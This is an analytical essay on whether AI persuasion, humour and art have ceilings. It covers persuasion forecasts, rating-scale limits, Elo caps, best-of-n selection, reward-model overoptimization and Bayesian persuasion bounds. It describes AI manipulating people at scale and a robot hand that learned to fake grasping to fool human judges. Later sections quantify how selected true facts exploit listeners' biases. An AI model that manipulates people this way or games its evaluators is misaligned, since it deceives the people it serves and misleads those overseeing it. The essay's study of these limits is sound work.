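# Are there ceilings on superhuman persuasion and aesthetic influence?

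## What a ceiling on persuasion or art would mean

Persuasion means changing people's beliefs, attitudes or choices through communication. Since about 2023, researchers have tested how well large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can persuade people, and executives, economists and bloggers have argued about how persuasive AI could become. Some expect machines that can talk almost anyone into almost anything, while others think the best human persuaders are already close to the limit. The same question arises for humour, charisma and art, because their success also depends on how people react.

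Unlike persuasion or art, chess has rules that determine who wins, whatever observers think of the play. Engines overtook the best human players around the turn of the century and kept improving, which is easy to see because the stronger engine wins. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent should take, on average, 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, or about 91 percent with a 400-point lead. Chess does have a ceiling, perfect play, which is fixed by the structure of the game. A joke, by contrast, can only be as funny as its audience finds it, so a cleverer comedian gains nothing once the audience is laughing as hard as it can.

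### Persuasion, manipulation, ceiling and headroom

Most experiments on persuasion measure attitudes. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 after reading a text or holding a conversation, and the persuasive effect is the average shift relative to a control group, in percentage points (pp). These experiments test only the influence of words. Outside the laboratory, people also change what they do because somebody pays or threatens them, and the meaning of a ceiling on persuasion depends a good deal on whether payments and threats count.

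*My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion* (2025) describes a month-long trial that raised the question of what counts as persuasion. The newsletter writer for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, opened a market and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no". Users could attempt nearly anything short of a crime to get a "yes". The writer put the chance of holding out at roughly 80 percent. A couple of hundred traders joined, some with arguments, some with cat pictures or threats of bad ratings. The writer gave in at the end, after users had pledged about $4,000 to charity and one of them had pleaded that the outcome would enter his family's lore. It is unclear whether they persuaded the writer or bought the result. An AI with a few thousand dollars to spend might have managed the same, and the writer was unsure how much credit the AI would then deserve. Superhuman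 persuasion looks almost trivially achievable if bribery and blackmail count, but much harder if only talk does, and some long-running disagreements about the term come down to this difference in definition.

Persuasion, in the strict sense, can usefully be defined as changing a person's view of their options without changing the options themselves. A bribe falls outside this definition because it adds a consequence to a choice, so the listener can weigh everything exactly as before and still choose differently. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. Usage varies, and the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* treats manipulation as something that can serve good ends, quoting Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, whose example is persuading people to drop bad habits and perhaps eat better.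 But the means matter more than the end. A chatbot that invents a diagnosis to get someone to eat vegetables has manipulated them even if their diet improves, whereas one that does so by explaining the evidence has persuaded them.

A ceiling is a level of human response that no further gain in the persuader's or artist's ability can exceed, under stated conditions. In symbols, let R(a, c) be the average response that a persuader of ability a obtains under conditions c, where c covers the audience, the subject, the medium and the time allowed. The ceiling is then

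C(c) = sup R(a, c), taken over all a,

the lowest value that no ability, however great, can beat. Headroom is C(c) minus the best result anyone has reached under c so far. Suppose people start at 40 out of 100 in their support for some policy, the best human canvasser brings them to 50 in ten minutes, and no possible speaker could bring them past 56. Headroom is 6 points. If an AI then reaches 54, it has beaten the canvasser by 4 points and has 2 left to gain.

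Under this definition, the ceiling depends heavily on the conditions. It may rise if the same speaker has a month instead of ten minutes, and fall if the speaker is forbidden to lie. A chess engine far better than any human could still lose to a mediocre player if it started with half its pieces, and a persuader limited to 500 words may be in a similar position. A claim that persuasion has a ceiling therefore means little unless it specifies the audience, the time available, and the channel.

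A ceiling is also different from the difficulty of reaching it. Some people doubt that AI will improve quickly at persuasion because training needs many checks of whether a message changed someone's mind, and each check is expensive. They may be right about the pace, but we couldn't infer from that how high R could go.

### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about "superhuman persuasion" tend to slide between four claims:

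1. AI persuades better than typical people.
2. AI persuades better than the best people at the same task.
3. AI has much headroom above the best people.
4. AI can make anyone do anything.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next. Beating typical people is a low bar, and *My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion* objects to calling it superhuman, because a chess program isn't superhuman just for beating randomly chosen opponents. It is more sensible to reserve "superhuman persuasion" for persuading better than the best humans at the same task, which requires naming the task and the humans. By that standard, the claim now has direct support for text conversations. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, his newsletter on AI research, quotes a June 2026 study that found frontier AI more persuasive than the most expert humans its researchers could recruit.

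Beating experts doesn't show how far an AI is from the ceiling, though. In the canvassing example, the AI that reached 54 would have achieved the same result if the ceiling had been 95. Finding the ceiling requires either a theory of why responses stop rising or a series of increasingly skilled persuaders whose gains shrink.

People also refute the idea that AI could make anyone do anything, which is easy, and conclude from this, without justification, that AI couldn't be much more persuasive than the best humans. A system could be twice as persuasive as the best human negotiator and still fail to persuade most people on most things they care about.

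### A scale from sales talk to remote control

Several different possibilities lie between "slightly better than a salesman" and "total control". A scale from an online forum where people discuss AI risk sorts them into five levels and splits the fourth in two.

| Level | What the AI could do | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Convince people of some things, such as a well-supported idea it is explaining, but less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesperson | People know they are talking to a machine and can close the laptop |
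| 2. Ordinary human | Match someone in your life who really wants something from you, or the best seller at the local car dealership | Much everyday persuasion is exchange, and an AI has no money, status or company of its own to offer |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Give people goals they would never have picked, up to devoting their lives to a cause | Very few humans have managed it, and circumstances may explain much of their success |
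| 4a. Hypnotic, through numbers | Apply leader-level persuasion to a great many people at once, with a version fitted to each | Campaigns and religions already tailor their messages to groups, and going from a hundred profiles to true individuals may add little |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that look incomprehensible | Hypnosis seems to need a willing and suggestible subject |
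| 5. Arbitrary control | Make a person do anything the body is capable of, perhaps with a burst of sound | Brains may be too chaotic to steer, too costly to simulate and too hard to observe |

The scale's author thinks we have already passed the lowest level and would be surprised by anything above 4a. This position is sceptical about mind control but still fairly alarming, since it allows for a machine that is as compelling as history's most charismatic leaders and can hold a separate conversation with each follower.

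Up to 4a, the AI uses the same methods as human persuaders, but more often and with better targeting. From 4b onward, it would need principles of influence that no human has found. One argument that such principles exist is that any action a person can perform corresponds to some state of the brain, so in principle some input might bring that state about. Researchers have also found "adversarial examples" for image and language models, which are harmless-looking inputs that make a model produce an output of the attacker's choosing. But these inputs are easiest to find with a full copy of the model's internal numbers, and a persuader sees only a person's words and perhaps a face. People who seem alike may respond differently to the same input, just as an attack that breaks one computer will usually do nothing to another that shows an identical screen but runs a different operating system.

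One weakness of the scale is that it mixes persuasive strength with reach. An AI with the skill of a decent salesperson and a hundred million listeners might change more minds than a single prophet, yet it has no obvious place on the scale.

### The forecasts and the doubts

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a post on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to strange outcomes. *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), cites that post alongside one from October 2026 by Elon Musk, who predicted that many people, possibly including himself, would get "one-shotted" by super-persuasive machines. In video games, the term means being beaten by a single blow.

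Altman's forecast is about the order in which abilities arrive, so it could come true even if the ceiling is only slightly above the best human. It might come true sooner in that case, because less progress would be needed. Musk's forecast, by contrast, requires a ceiling far above the best human.

The best-known denial that persuasion is unlimited comes from Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. In a 2023 80,000 Hours interview, *Bryan Caplan on why you should stop reading the news*, the host Rob Wiblin summarized Caplan's view as being that even a very intelligent machine can predict and manipulate only so much. Wiblin agreed, but added that nobody knows exactly where the limits lie. Caplan replied that "words don't work that way" and that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself".

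Caplan is very probably right, but his example is extreme, because ten words can convey almost nothing and the act runs against about the strongest interest a person has. Someone could agree with him and still believe that an AI could talk a fair share of people out of their savings over six months of daily conversation. Caplan's remark rules out arbitrary control, but it doesn't refute Wiblin's point that we don't know where the limits lie.

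A more general reason to doubt that persuasion can go far beyond the human level is that fields differ in how much skill they reward. Tic-tac-toe has a very low skill ceiling, since a child can learn perfect play in an afternoon. In chess and mathematics, which have clear rules, quick feedback and little noise, a tiny group is far better than everyone else. Persuasion lacks these features, its outcomes depend on context, and the other party adapts and often resists. Famous politicians usually rose to power once, in one country, at one moment, and we have no good record of anyone doing it in several very different societies. In sales, the argument goes, finding the right customers and making many attempts matter more than talent beyond a modest level. Some people also argue that because our ancestors' reproductive success depended on persuading others and hardly at all on proving theorems,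 the best humans may be nearer the limit in persuasion than in mathematics.

Suppose a better speaker shifts attitudes by 5 percentage points (pp) more than an ordinary one, while individual reactions vary with a standard deviation of 25 pp. In a single conversation, this noise would hide the difference, which is only a fifth of a standard deviation. Over 10,000 conversations, the standard error of the average falls to 25/√10,000 = 0.25 pp, and the 5 pp advantage is twenty times as large. A chatbot can hold that many conversations in a day, while a politician has only one career. Noise is therefore a good explanation for why history has no proven geniuses of persuasion, but weak evidence that none could exist. It does limit the value of planning. If nobody can foresee what a listener will say next, thinking twenty replies ahead is little better than thinking two ahead, and the returns to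 extra intelligence shrink quickly.

In *AI #92: Behind the Curve*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) finds the idea that humans are near the limit of persuasion so absurd that he hardly knows where to begin. He imagines an AI that imitates the best human persuaders, which we know is possible because they exist. It would also read every signal the listener gives off, think without a time limit between sentences, draw on a vast store of knowledge and never make a stupid or emotional mistake. It would rehearse using a Monte Carlo tree search, playing out many possible continuations of the conversation against simulated humans and picking the one that does best. He writes that the result would be "a persuasion monster", but leaves open how early in AI's development it would appear.

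Every item on that list raises ability. Whether listeners respond more as a result depends on why the best human persuaders fail. Mowshowitz's machine would do much better if they fail because they misread people, get tired or lack the right fact, but it would fail too if the listener has good reasons to say no. The tree search, the most inhuman part of the design, is only as good as the simulated listener. Much of the disagreement between Mowshowitz and the people who stress noise is therefore about how well a machine can predict one particular person's next reply, which could be tested.

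Both sides cite historical figures. A comment under Mowshowitz's post reproduces an exchange between two other bloggers, Scott Alexander and the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI as good at founding cults as L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that there could be a "super-Hubbard" who would win over people with no inclination to join cults. Alexander replied that anyone who claims a quantity can't exceed the most extreme value seen so far has the burden of proving it. He gave the example of an ancient Athenian, who might have assumed that the coldest day in Athens was the coldest possible temperature, although it took theory and careful experiment to find absolute zero. He also thought Hubbard was the wrong benchmark and pointed to Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members and was dictator of Germany about ten years later, and Muhammad, who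 began by converting his own family and ended as the ruler of Arabia. Alexander does not accuse Muhammad of manipulating anyone.

The temperature analogy removes one reason to be confident that the ceiling is low, but it gives no reason to be confident that the ceiling is high, because in some fields, such as tic-tac-toe, the best performance seen is the best possible. The biographies are weaker evidence than they look, because we remember the would-be leaders who succeeded and have forgotten thousands with similar gifts. Carl Jung thought of Hitler as a mouthpiece for what Germans already felt. If he was right, the demand for such a leader mattered as much as Hitler's skill. Rasputin's influence at the Russian court depended on the frightened empress's belief that he could heal her son, and it did not extend to the noblemen who killed him. These cases show that leader-level influence is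 possible with some audiences at some moments, but they don't show whether anyone could produce it at will.

### When the product is a poem

Success is usually harder to define in art than in persuasion. A canvasser knows which way opinion should move, but nobody can fully specify beforehand the response a poet is aiming for, and the standard for judging it shifts.

Altman and the economist Tyler Cowen argued about whether AI poetry has a ceiling in October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Cowen guessed that within a year some model would write a poem as good as the median poem by Pablo Neruda. On a scale of 1 to 10, he expected AI to reach 8.8 within a few years but doubted it would ever reach 10. He said developers grade outputs against rubrics, or written lists of criteria, and a truly great poem may have a quality that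 no rubric covers. Finding qualified graders is also a problem if no living poet writes 10s, and perhaps only humanity as a whole decides what a 10 is, through a slow historical process. Altman answered that people who can't write a 10 may still recognise one, and that their recognition might be the only signal needed to train a machine to write one.

His forecast was blunter: "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care." Readers care that a person wrote what they read. He compared this to chess, where the top players know that engines are far better but still care about beating the human across the board.

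An engine's moves are just as strong when nobody watches, but if a poem's greatness depends even partly on how much it matters to readers, it is odd to call a poem a perfect 10 when it leaves them indifferent. Altman describes two responses, one to the words on the page and one to the words as somebody's work, and they need not have the same ceiling. Better writing can strengthen the first, but it can't make the author human, so for a reader who knows the source, the second may stay limited however good the lines become.

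### Where a ceiling could come from

Several things could limit the influence of persuasion or art. The measuring scale has a maximum, so a listener who already answers 100 out of 100 can't register any further effect. A listener who reasons well will move about as far as the evidence warrants and will discount a speaker with an obvious motive. A conversation carries a limited amount of information in each direction, which restricts what the persuader can learn about the listener and what the listener can take in. People differ, so a message or song that moves one person may not move another. Outside an experiment, most people aren't paying attention, and those who are may forget within a month.

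## Limits that come from rating scales and human judges

On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who rates a policy at 80 can raise their rating by only 20 points, however good the argument, while someone who rates it at 30 can raise it by 70. For a whole audience, the largest possible average increase is 100 minus the average starting score, so an audience that starts at 85 can rise by at most 15 points. As persuaders improved, their measured effects would level off there, even if the best persuaders left people much more willing to donate, campaign or argue for the policy.

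A partial remedy is to restate an effect as a share of the available room. If a person starts at s and ends at f, the share for an upward push is

(f − s) / (100 − s),

and for a downward push it is (s − f) / s. A speaker who brings someone from 40 to 50 has used 10 of 60 available points, or 17 percent. Another who brings someone from 80 to 86 has used 6 of 20, or 30 percent, so the second speaker did worse in points but better by share. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, stated their main result in this form. They had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talk with the model GPT-4 Turbo, and belief fell by about 20 percent. A fall of that size takes one person from 80 to 64 and another from 50 to 40.

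Expressing effects as a share of the room left on the scale can make very different results look alike. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on two large experiments, reports that the most persuasive AI set-up in one of them moved opinion by 16 points on average and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at first. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, the whole sample started at 50 and those who disagreed started at 25. The effects would then be 32 and 35 percent of the room left, and most of the 10-point difference between them would have come from the scale.

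But people don't always move by a constant share of the distance left on the scale. The political scientist Alexander Coppock, cited in Velez and Liu's *Confronting Core Issues* (2024), found across many survey experiments that people shifted by about the same number of points wherever they started. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Bai, Voelkel and colleagues even found larger shifts among people who were already supportive. In two experiments from late 2022, on a smoking ban and an assault weapons ban, each extra point of initial support added about 0.05 points to the effect of an AI-written message, so someone at 80 moved about 3 points further than someone at 20. This is not strong evidence, because the analysis was exploratory and messages written by people showed no such pattern, but it does show that the top of a scale need not reduce the effect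 on supporters. The average effects were only 2 to 4 points, which left most supporters plenty of room to move. The top of the scale matters when effects are large or when many people start very close to it.

### Weaker convictions, but not stronger ones

One experiment with GPT-4 produced the kind of lopsided result that would appear if many people's ratings were already near the top of the scale. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports on 1,968 people who discussed issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy with the model. The researchers randomly assigned GPT-4 to strengthen each participant's stated view, weaken it, or talk about something other than politics. Conversations meant to weaken a view lowered people's confidence in it for up to 21 days, while those meant to strengthen a view had no detectable effect.

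Sevi and Mekik state a similar finding more cautiously in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*. Among the 1,293 adults who took part in both waves of their experiment, GPT-4 reduced confidence by about 4 percentage points on average, and did so "more reliably" than it increased confidence.

The scale alone could produce this asymmetry. Suppose people begin with an average confidence of 80 out of 100, and GPT-4 moves them 5 percent of the way to the end of the scale in whichever direction it argues. Confidence would fall by 4 points when it argues against a view and rise by 1 point when it argues in favour. With about 430 people in each of three groups, and a standard deviation of 20 points in individual changes, the standard error of a difference between two groups is 20 × √(2/430), or about 1.4 points. The experiment would detect the fall but probably miss the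 rise.

Another plausible explanation is psychological. People who hold a view firmly have usually heard the case for it, so a chatbot that repeats the case tells them little, whereas some of the objections may be new to them. People who start near 50 can help distinguish the two explanations because they have equal room to move in both directions. Among them, the asymmetry should disappear if the scale is responsible, but some of it should remain if the cause is familiarity with the arguments.

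Another approach is to build a measure that people are less likely to max out. Velez and Liu did this because they were testing a theory that people with extreme attitudes are the most likely to become more extreme, and an ordinary scale has no room to record that change. They asked participants which issues mattered most to them and had GPT-3 write arguments against their positions. In the later experiments, they replaced single questions with sets of questions about how extreme people's positions were and how strongly they would defend them. On these measures, vitriolic attacks strengthened attitudes, while a civil counterargument did not. People with deeply held views evidently could still move further in the same direction. But insulting a belief is very different from arguing for it, as the chatbot did, so this doesn't tell us whether GPT-4 strengthened convictions in a way the confidence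 scale missed. I would not read the GPT-4 result as a ceiling on reinforcement until someone repeats the experiment with participants who start in the middle of the scale.

### When some verdicts are coin flips

Asking people which of two works is better avoids a fixed top mark. If one system wins a share P of its comparisons with another, its Elo lead is

D = 400 × log10(P / (1 − P)),

which is the chess formula solved for the rating gap. This lead grows without limit as P approaches 1.

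With human judges, P may never get close to 1, because some of them are tired, careless or indifferent. Suppose that a share α of verdicts are coin flips, and that in the rest the better system wins with probability p. Then

P = α/2 + (1 − α)p.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this formula to language models acting as judges, but it also fits distracted people. A perfect system has p = 1, so its win rate is 1 − α/2. If 40 percent of verdicts are coin flips, the perfect system wins the other 60 percent and half of the coin flips, or 80 percent in total. That gives it a rating lead of 400 × log10(4), or about 241 points, which is the largest lead any system can have with these judges.

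| Share of coin flips | Highest possible win rate | Largest direct Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | No limit |
| 10% | 95% | 512 |
| 20% | 90% | 382 |
| 40% | 80% | 241 |
| 60% | 70% | 147 |

A figure of 40 percent may be less extreme than it sounds. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that on one website where visitors compare answers from two AI models, 18.7 percent of votes were ties and another 17.0 percent were for "both are bad", so more than a third named no winner. These voters weren't choosing at random, though, and many would presumably have picked a winner if one of the answers had been superb. The cap holds only if judges keep choosing at random when the difference in quality becomes obvious, which is more likely if they are careless than if they merely have no preference between the answers.

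Careless judges are also the easier problem to fix. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses the votes to estimate each rater's probability of choosing at random. If half the raters never choose at random and the other half do so 80 percent of the time, the overall rate is 40 percent. Discarding the second half's votes removes the cap.

A chain of intermediate rivals can show a much larger gap than a direct contest, even when some verdicts are random. Suppose each of six systems beats the next in 70 percent of comparisons, and 40 percent of all verdicts are coin flips. Each step is worth 147 points, so the five steps from top to bottom add up to 736. If the best system meets the worst directly, the coin flips cap its win rate at 80 percent, and it wins just under that, for a gap of about 241 points. The chain shows a larger gap because close rivals have win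 rates below the cap, where differences in quality still affect the votes. Even 736 is too small, because without coin flips each system would beat the next 83 percent of the time and the five steps would add up to about 1,400 points.

Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) point out in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* that the rating gaps between successive players add up to the gap measured directly between the first and last only when the Elo model holds exactly. In their experiments on board games, the two figures differed. They also discuss the "depth" of a game, the length of the longest line of players in which each beats the next at least 60 percent of the time. They estimate a depth of about 16 for chess, 4 for backgammon, and 1 or 2 for poker.

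It would be useful to measure depth for jokes or poems. Researchers could line up writers of increasing skill and count the steps readers can tell apart before their preferences become a toss-up. Great depth wouldn't prove that the contest is about anything worthwhile, however. Cauwet and colleagues note that many silly contests are very deep, such as comparing who has the largest bank account number. A contest in length could also be deep if readers simply preferred longer answers, which is why *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French comparison site, adjusts its ratings for formatting and other features of presentation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) makes the general point that ratings from separate contests have no common zero, so we can't subtract a novelist's rating among novelists from an AI's rating among AIs.

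### Choosing the best of many attempts

Judges can also help to decide what a system produces. In best-of-n, the system writes n candidates and a judge keeps the best one. Suppose the quality of the candidates follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The expected quality of the winner is then μ + σm(n), where

m(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx.

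Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. The value of m is about 1.63 for 12 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 3.24 for 1,000. Someone who drafts a dozen jokes and keeps the funniest therefore gets about half the improvement of a machine that drafts a thousand. For very large n, m(n) grows roughly like √(2 ln n), so even with a million candidates it is only about 4.9.

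The returns shrink quickly, but this formula has no ceiling because a normal distribution has no upper limit. If there is a limit to how funny a joke can be, the best of n will approach it. We can't use best-of-n to determine whether such a limit exists, because the answer depends on the shape we assume for the distribution.

A fallible judge lowers the gain from choosing the best of many candidates. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and both follow normal distributions, the gain is halved. Choosing from 1,000 candidates then yields 1.62 standard deviations, about as much as a perfect judge gets from 12.

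People can't read thousands of drafts for every request, so developers usually train a reward model to predict how people would rate an output, then use its scores to choose among drafts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system optimizes too strongly for those scores. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller proxy models on labels from the gold model, used each proxy to select outputs, and checked how the gold model scored them.

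For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − bd).

The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected outputs have moved from what the original model would write. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 candidates gives d ≈ 2.4. The constant a sets how quickly the score rises at first, and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. The slope, a − 2bd, is zero at d = a/2b, where the score peaks at a²/4b. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400. Beyond that, extra candidates lower the gold score even though the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

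Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy don't explain the decline. In the simplest case, where the proxy's score is true quality plus independent normal noise, selection partly favors outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores, but true quality keeps rising.

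The height of the peak depends on the proxy, so the peak isn't a ceiling on how much an audience can like something. When Gao and colleagues made the proxy larger but kept the same gold judge and writing model, b shrank and the gold score peaked higher. The smaller proxies' peaks were therefore below the highest score the gold judge could give. The experiment also had no human audience, so even the highest peak is evidence only about one model's scores.

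Gao and colleagues also found that training the proxy on more comparisons raised the gold score, but they had no simple formula for the effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. This growth has no ceiling, but it is extremely slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

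The score kept growing even when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed 33.6 percent of the labels. Noise that would cap a measured win rate therefore doesn't necessarily limit what a system learns, because errors in many separate verdicts tend to cancel out. Aouad and colleagues also review methods, such as combining several reward models, that reduce the fall but don't eliminate it.

### Recognising work better than any seen before

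These experiments assume that the final judge ranks every output correctly, however good it is. Altman made a similar assumption when he suggested that people who can't write a perfect poem could still recognise one.

Even with a perfect judge, a system may have trouble finding such work. In the mathematical model that Aouad and colleagues use, the system has no information about a response that nobody has compared with another, so it estimates that the response is average. It therefore can't identify a response better than the best one already judged. Real reward models do better because they generalise from features that good responses share, but Gao and colleagues' proxies also went wrong by generalising beyond familiar examples.

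Whether people can recognise unprecedented quality depends on what they are judging. They can recognise an exceptionally funny joke because they laugh harder at it than at any earlier one. But a judge of legal arguments or medical advice can be fooled, because an argument or advice can seem sound when it isn't. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it was not. Once judges can no longer tell real quality from its appearance, further optimisation may improve only the appearance.

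Some evidence suggests that judges become more demanding as the work gets better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines a rise in "both are bad" votes and attributes to the judges the part that can't be explained by changes in the prompts, the models and the website. If people demand more after using better models, they must have noticed that those models were better. But their absolute ratings could still stay flat as the systems improve, because their standards have risen too.

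Persuasion depends less on recognition, because researchers can measure whether opinions changed without asking anyone to grade the message. Bai and colleagues note that messages people rate highly often persuade, but that thinking better of a message doesn't necessarily change someone's attitude. People can also change their minds after hearing an argument they would have called mediocre.

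## How far a reasoning listener can be moved

A listener's own reasoning may limit a persuader even when nobody grades the message. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out how far a persuader can move a listener who is fully rational and knows exactly what the persuader wants. The listener updates by Bayes's rule, multiplying their prior odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

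### A prosecutor and a rational judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 30 percent, and the judge convicts if her estimate reaches 50 percent. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 percent of the time.

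The prosecutor can do better with a deliberately imprecise test. Suppose it flags every guilty defendant and also 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the test flags 30 of each. A judge who sees a flag correctly concludes that the chance of guilt is 50 percent, and convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the test to win more convictions.

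No test can beat 60 percent. Evidence may raise or lower a Bayesian's belief, but the average over all possible results has to equal the starting belief. If the judge ends up at 50 percent or higher in a share q of cases, those cases alone contribute at least 0.5q to the average. The average is 0.3, so q can't exceed 0.6. In general, for a listener who starts with belief p and acts only at belief t or above, the highest possible chance of action is

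min(1, p/t).

The threshold t depends on the stakes. If acting gains the listener G when the claim is true and costs them L when it is false, they should act once their belief reaches L/(G + L). Equal stakes give a threshold of 50 percent, and a loss nine times the gain gives 90 percent. Some invented examples show how quickly the bound falls:

| What the persuader wants | Starting belief that it is right | Belief needed to act | Highest chance of success |
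|---|---|---|---|
| A visit to a new restaurant | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| A switch to an unfamiliar medicine | 10% | 80% | 12.5% |
| The listener's savings, sent to a stranger | 1% | 95% | 1.1% |
| An act the listener thinks almost certainly terrible | 0.0001% | 99% | About one in a million |

The last row covers Caplan's example of ten words that make someone kill themselves, and would still apply even with ten million words. The third row is less comforting, because 1.1 percent of a hundred million listeners is 1.1 million people.

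### Why more talk does not raise the limit

Sending more messages doesn't raise the limit on a persuader's chance of bringing a Bayesian listener to a given level of belief. A Bayesian who expected to be more convinced tomorrow would already be more convinced today, so at every point in a conversation the expected next belief equals the current one. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. Suppose the listener starts with belief p, and the persuader talks until that belief reaches t or eventually gives up. The average final belief is still p, and the successes alone contribute at least t times their probability to that average, so the chance of ever reaching t is at most p/t, the same bound as for a single message. Extra time can help a persuader reach this bound if one message can't carry enough evidence.

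The bound averages over cases where the claim is true and cases where it is false. When the claim is false, the persuader faces a tighter limit. In that case it is the listener's odds, rather than their probability, that keep the same average throughout the conversation, so the chance of ever reaching t is at most

[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − t)/t].

For the prosecutor this gives 3/7, which is the share of innocent defendants the test flags. If a listener gives a claim a 5 percent chance of being true and must be 90 percent sure to act, the chance of persuading them to act is at most 5.6 percent overall, but only 0.6 percent if the claim is false. True claims have no such limit, since enough evidence can convince any Bayesian who hasn't ruled them out. Good reasoning therefore protects people from falsehoods but leaves them very open to persuasion.

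### What happens when the assumptions fail

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader and the listener start with the same belief, that the listener applies Bayes's rule, that the persuader reports results honestly, and that nobody changes the listener's payoffs with bribes or threats.

A persuader gains nothing by abandoning honest reporting as long as the listener remains rational. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would serve the persuader better, so their bound also covers bluffing and withholding. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) examines a persuader who can run extra tests and choose which results to show. This persuader can do worse than the honest one if the listener is unsure how many tests were run. A judge who suspects that the prosecutor ran five tests and showed only the best result will discount that result.

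The best test is also fragile, because it leaves the judge exactly indifferent between the two verdicts. If the judge is a little more worried about convicting the innocent and needs to be 55 percent sure of guilt, the original test wins no convictions, though a slightly stricter test could still win them in 54.5 percent of cases. Robertson reworked the example with a loss-averse judge and likewise found that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates that aversion. Knowing the listener can therefore be very valuable even when it does not change the ceiling.

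The bound p/t limits the chance of success as the listener sees it, so the real success rate can be higher if the persuader and listener start with different beliefs. For example, if people give each claim in a set a 5 percent chance of being true, but half the claims are true, an honest persuader with good evidence could convince them of that half. The bound therefore doesn't prevent a persuader from correcting people's mistakes, which may be part of why GPT-4 Turbo could reduce belief in conspiracy theories so much.

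The theory also assumes that listeners have already thought of every argument. Real people haven't, so a valid argument can move them even if it contains no new facts. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Zachary Wojtowicz that finding persuasive messages is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. A machine that can search through far more arguments than a person can may therefore have an advantage even over a careful listener.

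A listener's departures from Bayes's rule can help or hurt the persuader. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes several that psychologists and economists have found in people. Some people are conservative and change their beliefs less than the evidence warrants. A judge who moves half as far as Bayes's rule requires won't convict unless the evidence justifies a 70 percent belief in guilt, which lowers the highest achievable conviction rate from 60 to 43 percent. Others read too much into evidence. If the judge treats each piece as though it had arrived twice, the highest rate rises from 60 to 76 percent.

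Base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to one's starting belief, also removes the protection against long conversations. Suppose a judge takes the square root of their current odds of guilt at every message, before adding any new evidence. If the messages had no content, the judge's belief in guilt would still rise from 30 percent to 40 percent after one message and 47 percent after three.

### When listeners forget that someone chose the evidence

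Probably the most important mistake for a persuader to exploit is to treat selected evidence as if it were a fair sample. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. A persuader then offers independent facts, all true, each of which is 1.2 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true. A listener who ignores the selection multiplies the odds by 1.2 each time, so after n facts they are

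(1/9) × 1.2ⁿ.

The listener's belief is about 50 percent after 12 facts and about 99 percent (odds of about 95 to 1) after 37. These numbers of facts are realistic, since the June 2026 study of AI against expert humans recorded conversations with about this many claims.

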